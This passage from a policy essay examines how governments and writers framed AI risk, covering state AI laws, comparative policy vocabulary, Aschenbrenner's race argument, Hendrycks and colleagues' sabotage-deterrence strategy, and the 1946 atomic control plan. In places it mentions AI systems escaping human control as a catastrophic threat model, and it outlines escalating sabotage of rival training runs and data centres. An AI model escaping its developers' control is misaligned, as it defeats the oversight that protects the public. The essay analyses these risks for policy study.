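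Hogarth and Bengio also carried the letter's concerns into bodies that wrote tests, reports and codes. This influence may have lasted longer than that of any speech, though a search for quotations would easily miss it. Signing the letter, however, was not necessarily the reason for these appointments. Governments wanted people who understood the technology, and the Institute had already persuaded many of them to sign.

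### From alarm to routine regulation

American states turned some of the fear into law, and California's two attempts show how the proposals changed in the process. Bareis and colleagues describe the first bill, SB 1047, as co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety. It would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Developers would also have needed the ability to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

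A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which the same state senator, Scott Wiener, had written with advice from experts Newsom had appointed. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. It does not require them to prove a model is safe before they train or release it.

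The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The possible causes it lists include a model that escapes its developer's control. This threshold is far below extinction. Lawmakers needed a number that a court could apply, and the extinction statement contained nothing a court could measure. The lower threshold may also let regulators learn from smaller disasters before a larger one occurs.

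New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature's version of June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that prohibition. From January 2027 large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These requirements may not last, since the White House wants federal rules to override state ones. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal, not yet enacted, that would override state rules without creating a new regulator.

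*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* provides the most systematic evidence on how governments responded to the warnings, analysing official texts of 2023 to 2025 from the United States, the EU and China as networks of words. The software linked two words if they appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, and kept some links between very common words that this rule would have removed. The study then measured how many links each word had, which words were linked to other well-connected words, and which words clustered most closely around "safety".

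| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Most influential terms, through links to other influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |

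The paper concludes that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve by managing its risks, and China as part of the infrastructure of an orderly society. The paper calls this "structural incommensurability" and argues that governments fail to coordinate, even when they share values, because they are not regulating the same thing. The Bletchley Declaration illustrates this, since each signatory could agree to prevent "catastrophic harm" and then regulate something different at home.

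The paper's conclusion states the contrast more firmly than its measurements justify. "Right" is more connected in the American texts (0.367) than in the European ones (0.306), which does not fit well with the idea that rights are Europe's special concern. Word associations reflect how officials write, not what inspectors do. The American texts include Biden's Executive Order, which Trump revoked before the end of the period. The paper also assumes, without testing, that governments securitized AI. Its results suggest they did not, because the most influential words concern paperwork, ordinary sectors of the economy and labels on content, which is the vocabulary of normal administration.

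Judged by Floyd's test and by the stricter one, the responses compare as follows.

| Who | Repeated the claim about survival | Changed behaviour and cited the threat | Took extraordinary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak quoted the extinction statement | Yes: a summit and a safety institute | No |
| European Union | Von der Leyen repeated the warning | Partly: rules on systemic risk in an Act already under negotiation | No |
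| United States | No, only "risks" | Partly: company commitments and a reporting rule, justified mostly by other harms; Trump revoked the order in 2025 | No, though the reporting rule relied on a Korean War law |
| United Nations | Guterres repeated the warning | Partly: advisory and scientific bodies | No |
| China | No, but it accepted "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley | No: its rules on content continued earlier policy | No |
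| AI companies | Three chief executives signed the extinction statement | Partly: conditional promises, then outside evaluators in 2026 | No laboratory paused |

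## The rival framing of AI as a threat to the nation

None of the governments that repeated the warnings of 2023 took an emergency measure on humanity's behalf, but the United States had already taken an unusual measure on its own behalf, which no open letter had requested. In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, it stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, arguing that they would strengthen the Chinese armed forces.

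The chip ban belongs to a different way of securitizing AI, with the nation as the referent object. In this framing, the danger is that a rival state gets the technology first, and the nation stays safe by staying ahead. Anyone who accepts both this framing and the 2023 warnings therefore has reasons both to speed up AI development and to slow it down.

### The free world and its rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the national case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that in the race to artificial general intelligence "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The threat he described came from authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that such a government could use superintelligence to conquer other countries and make its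 rule at home permanent, with robot police that would never join a rebellion.

Aschenbrenner compared the stakes to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 people while killing at least 20,000. He attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argued that superintelligence could produce decades of military progress in a few years, so a country one to three years ahead might have a similar advantage. That country might even be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them.

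This follows the Copenhagen School's pattern closely. It has a mortal threat, a way out through winning, and, unlike the pause letter, a point after which the loser is "permanently left behind". Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

He also saw dangers to humanity as a whole. He thought the greatest existential risk from AGI was that people would use it to invent new means of mass death, and he expected superhuman systems to be very hard to control. He thought developers might need to delay for six months at a critical moment, the same period the Future of Life Institute had proposed. But he believed only a country with a comfortable lead could take that time. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend some of the lead on safety, but if it were only two months ahead, it would have to keep racing. He called hopes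 for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because whoever broke it would gain too much, and he suggested waiting until China knew it had lost the race before offering it a deal.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class Aschenbrenner's essay as threat-based national securitization, in which the United States represents the free world. But the "free world" is larger than any nation, and it was the referent object of one side in the Cold War. The essay therefore revived the kind of macrosecuritization that Russell and Einstein asked their readers to set aside in 1955.

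According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so the charge of self-interest that critics made against AI executives in 2023 applies to him too. Washington has not done all that he expected. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay's forecasts with events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted.

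### Hendrycks changes the referent object

The Center for AI Safety left any remedy out of its extinction statement. Two years later its director, Dan Hendrycks, proposed one with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), argues that the most effective way to deal with AI is to view it "through a national security lens". It cites the extinction statement, the first work in its bibliography, as evidence that pioneers of the field had existential concerns.

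They name three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They write that loss of control could be severe enough to "permanently undermine national security". This wording is milder than "omnicide", which they call the same disaster elsewhere, but it puts the danger in terms that a defence ministry would recognise.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Aschenbrenner about trying to win the race to superintelligence. They argue that a state in this race endangers every other state, because it could either lose control of the technology or use it to dominate the others. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A worried government could begin with espionage, then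 covertly tamper with a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally use missiles. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to escalate in this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an alliance to protect humanity by threatening data centres, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten them in their own interest, and deny recommending any attack. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause, and that no government could check whether the others had stopped.

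| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Society, humanity and "our civilization" | Humanity, by implication | The free world, led by the United States | States and, through them, human security |
| From whom or what | Racing AI labs and the minds they might build | Extinction from AI | Authoritarian powers, chiefly China | Rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI |
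| Means of protection | A pause, then safety rules | None given | A lead of about two years | Threats of sabotage, controls on chips and dangerous models, and national strength |
| Place of other states | Possible enforcers of a moratorium | None given | Opponents who must lose before they will bargain | Rivals who share an interest in restraint |

### Sears on why the nation usually wins

Nathan Sears, who proposed existential security as a policy framework, wrote his doctoral thesis on the contest between these two framings. He died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, six days before the date on the pause letter. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the thesis abstract.

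Sears reasoned that because there is no world authority, the great powers must decide together whether a threat to humanity gets an exceptional response. Within each power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. The powers may reach a consensus if the first group prevails, but if the second does, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat" and each power looks after itself. Sears thought three things influenced the result: the stability of the balance of power, the sway that domestic groups on either side had over the government, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats.

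According to Haydn Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, Sears judged that the great powers had accepted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as existential threats that called for extraordinary action. He classed climate change, biodiversity loss, the abolition of nuclear weapons and the international control of atomic energy as failures to win that acceptance. He put AI among the failures before either of the 2023 texts appeared.

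Belfield doubted that the ban on biological weapons belonged among the successes, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He suggested the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great powers cooperating. It is a good example, but it doesn't fit Sears's theory neatly, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences out of national self-interest. Neither wanted the other to be able to attack without fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same treaty as a model for AI.

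The theory also risks being circular. If rivalry is the evidence that the national framing won, then saying that the national framing caused the rivalry explains very little. The theory is useful only if one can see the framing's influence before the outcome, as one can with atomic energy.

### The atomic plan of 1946

Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes a movement of scientists, under way before the first nuclear test in July 1945, that wanted a world state to be the only owner of nuclear weapons. Governments quickly took up a milder form of the idea. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission.

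In Washington, a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out how international control of nuclear energy might operate. Control was difficult because the same uranium and much of the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals of the period began with this dual use. The panel did not trust inspectors to catch every diversion of material to weapons, so it wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, which would be spread over several countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert all the others well before it had a weapon.

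President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", a line Lewis-Jones quotes. This was a very clear securitizing move on behalf of humanity. But Baruch had added a guarantee that violators would be punished, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would also give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.

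Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll to test its effect on warships.

All three of Sears's conditions favoured the nation. The balance of power was unstable because the United States had a monopoly that everybody expected to end. At home, the scientists were competing with generals and with Congress, which that summer banned sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. As for the leaders, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. Truman told Baruch in July that the country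 should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

The sociologist Edward Shils reports in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union twice refused to accept the majority's reports, in December 1946 and September 1947, and that the majority judged the Soviet proposals of June 1947 inadequate. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

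Two later explanations give time a larger role. The lock-in article argues that by the time people agreed on the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb. Deterrence also seemed to prevent major wars, though its failure would bring a far worse one, and each generation could leave that risk to the next. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policymakers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which suggests that officials come to see them as permanent conditions instead of emergencies.

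### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of Aschenbrenner have drawn on Sears's findings. They regard his forecast of a race with China as a securitizing move that could help bring the race about. The kind of government project he expects would cost so much that politicians could justify it only by convincing people that the nation's survival depended on it. Without that belief, AGI might take much longer to arrive. A pause would also cost less than it seems to, because governments would only be declining to buy something very expensive.

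The critics also doubt that a leading country would ever use its lead to work on safety. Officials who equate supremacy with survival do not easily relax. The Manhattan Project continued after Allied intelligence learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, who later signed the Russell-Einstein manifesto, was one of very few scientists who left. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. Finally, if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to strike before a rival finished building it. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

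Defenders of the national framing can answer that rivals act regardless of what Americans write. In 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. If Stalin never considered international control, no change of tone in Washington would have won him over. Biological weapons are an even better example for this side. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union did not show the same restraint and secretly broke the ban that followed.

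This reply shows that a race can start without securitizing language and that a country which stops may be stopping alone, but it doesn't show that the language makes no difference. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute was already describing a race, but it was between companies, which a government can stop. No higher authority exists to stop two governments that each believe their survival depends on winning. The national framing can turn a race between companies into one between governments, even if it did not start either.

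Conditions are also better than in 1946 in one respect. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon that the United States already had. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender it or accept inferiority, though each would still need a way to check on the other.

### When guarding one nation protects others

The two framings do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adopt Buzan and Wæver's idea that security claims at different levels can have positive or negative links. A link is positive when a state's efforts to protect itself also make others safer. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models will do in biology and laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. The government would be acting for its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic would also protect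 people in other countries.

They add that a state can act alone more easily than it can negotiate with everyone, so national measures may come first and agreements later. They point out that states dismantled biological weapons programmes for national reasons before negotiating the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example from the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in the former Soviet Union. It did this to protect itself, but the effect was to make everyone safer.

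The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is a more difficult case. A government may order companies to guard their weights so that China cannot copy them, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this could still help the world by keeping the weights from criminals and terrorists too. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock the labs down against Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists but not a superpower. They think stopping a superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. Such tight security would also raise the risk of sabotage, because a rival that cannot see inside a project may assume the worst.

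Protecting the nation also protects humanity when the danger would hurt the rival too and the protection does not depend on being ahead of the rival. Safeguards against pathogens meet both conditions. A lead over the rival does not, because only one country can be ahead. If countries rely on a lead for protection, each has a reason to cut its safety work, and eventually perhaps a reason to attack.

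Cutting AI safety work in the name of national security can make the nation less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, even during a nuclear arms race. They argue that AI developers now use an arms race with China to excuse much vaguer standards, and that armed forces which adopt unreliable systems will give their enemies weaknesses to exploit. They also criticize the humanity framing, arguing that talk of "existential" risk has been used to excuse vague standards too.

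Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would be the most ambitious positive link, because fear for the nation would produce the slowdown that the pause letter asked for in humanity's name. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides, but argues that it would only delay the most advanced AI. Deterrence also risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, governments would have only missiles left to threaten each other with, and the link would turn negative, with fear for the nation endangering humanity.

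### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Rishi Sunak had presented Britain's AI Safety Institute as the country's contribution to the safety of the world. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and that it would protect British citizens "and those of our allies".

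Under the two tests above, the link has mostly stayed positive. The institute continued to examine models for dangerous abilities and study how people might lose control of them. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including its Canadian counterpart. If it finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the fault, users everywhere benefit. Britain could also take this approach because it was not trying to build the most powerful model, so its idea of security did not require speed.

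The change still had drawbacks. Critics who had objected to talk of extinction in 2023 had the most reason to complain, because the government kept its focus on catastrophic risks and dropped bias. An institute that works closely with the security services may also find it harder to share its results with China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The American institute, which had opened at about the same time, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. It continued to test for cyber and biological risks, but its new duties included assessing "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition. That September it published a comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. The findings about security flaws were useful to DeepSeek's users in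 any country, but the ranking was useful mainly to the Americans.
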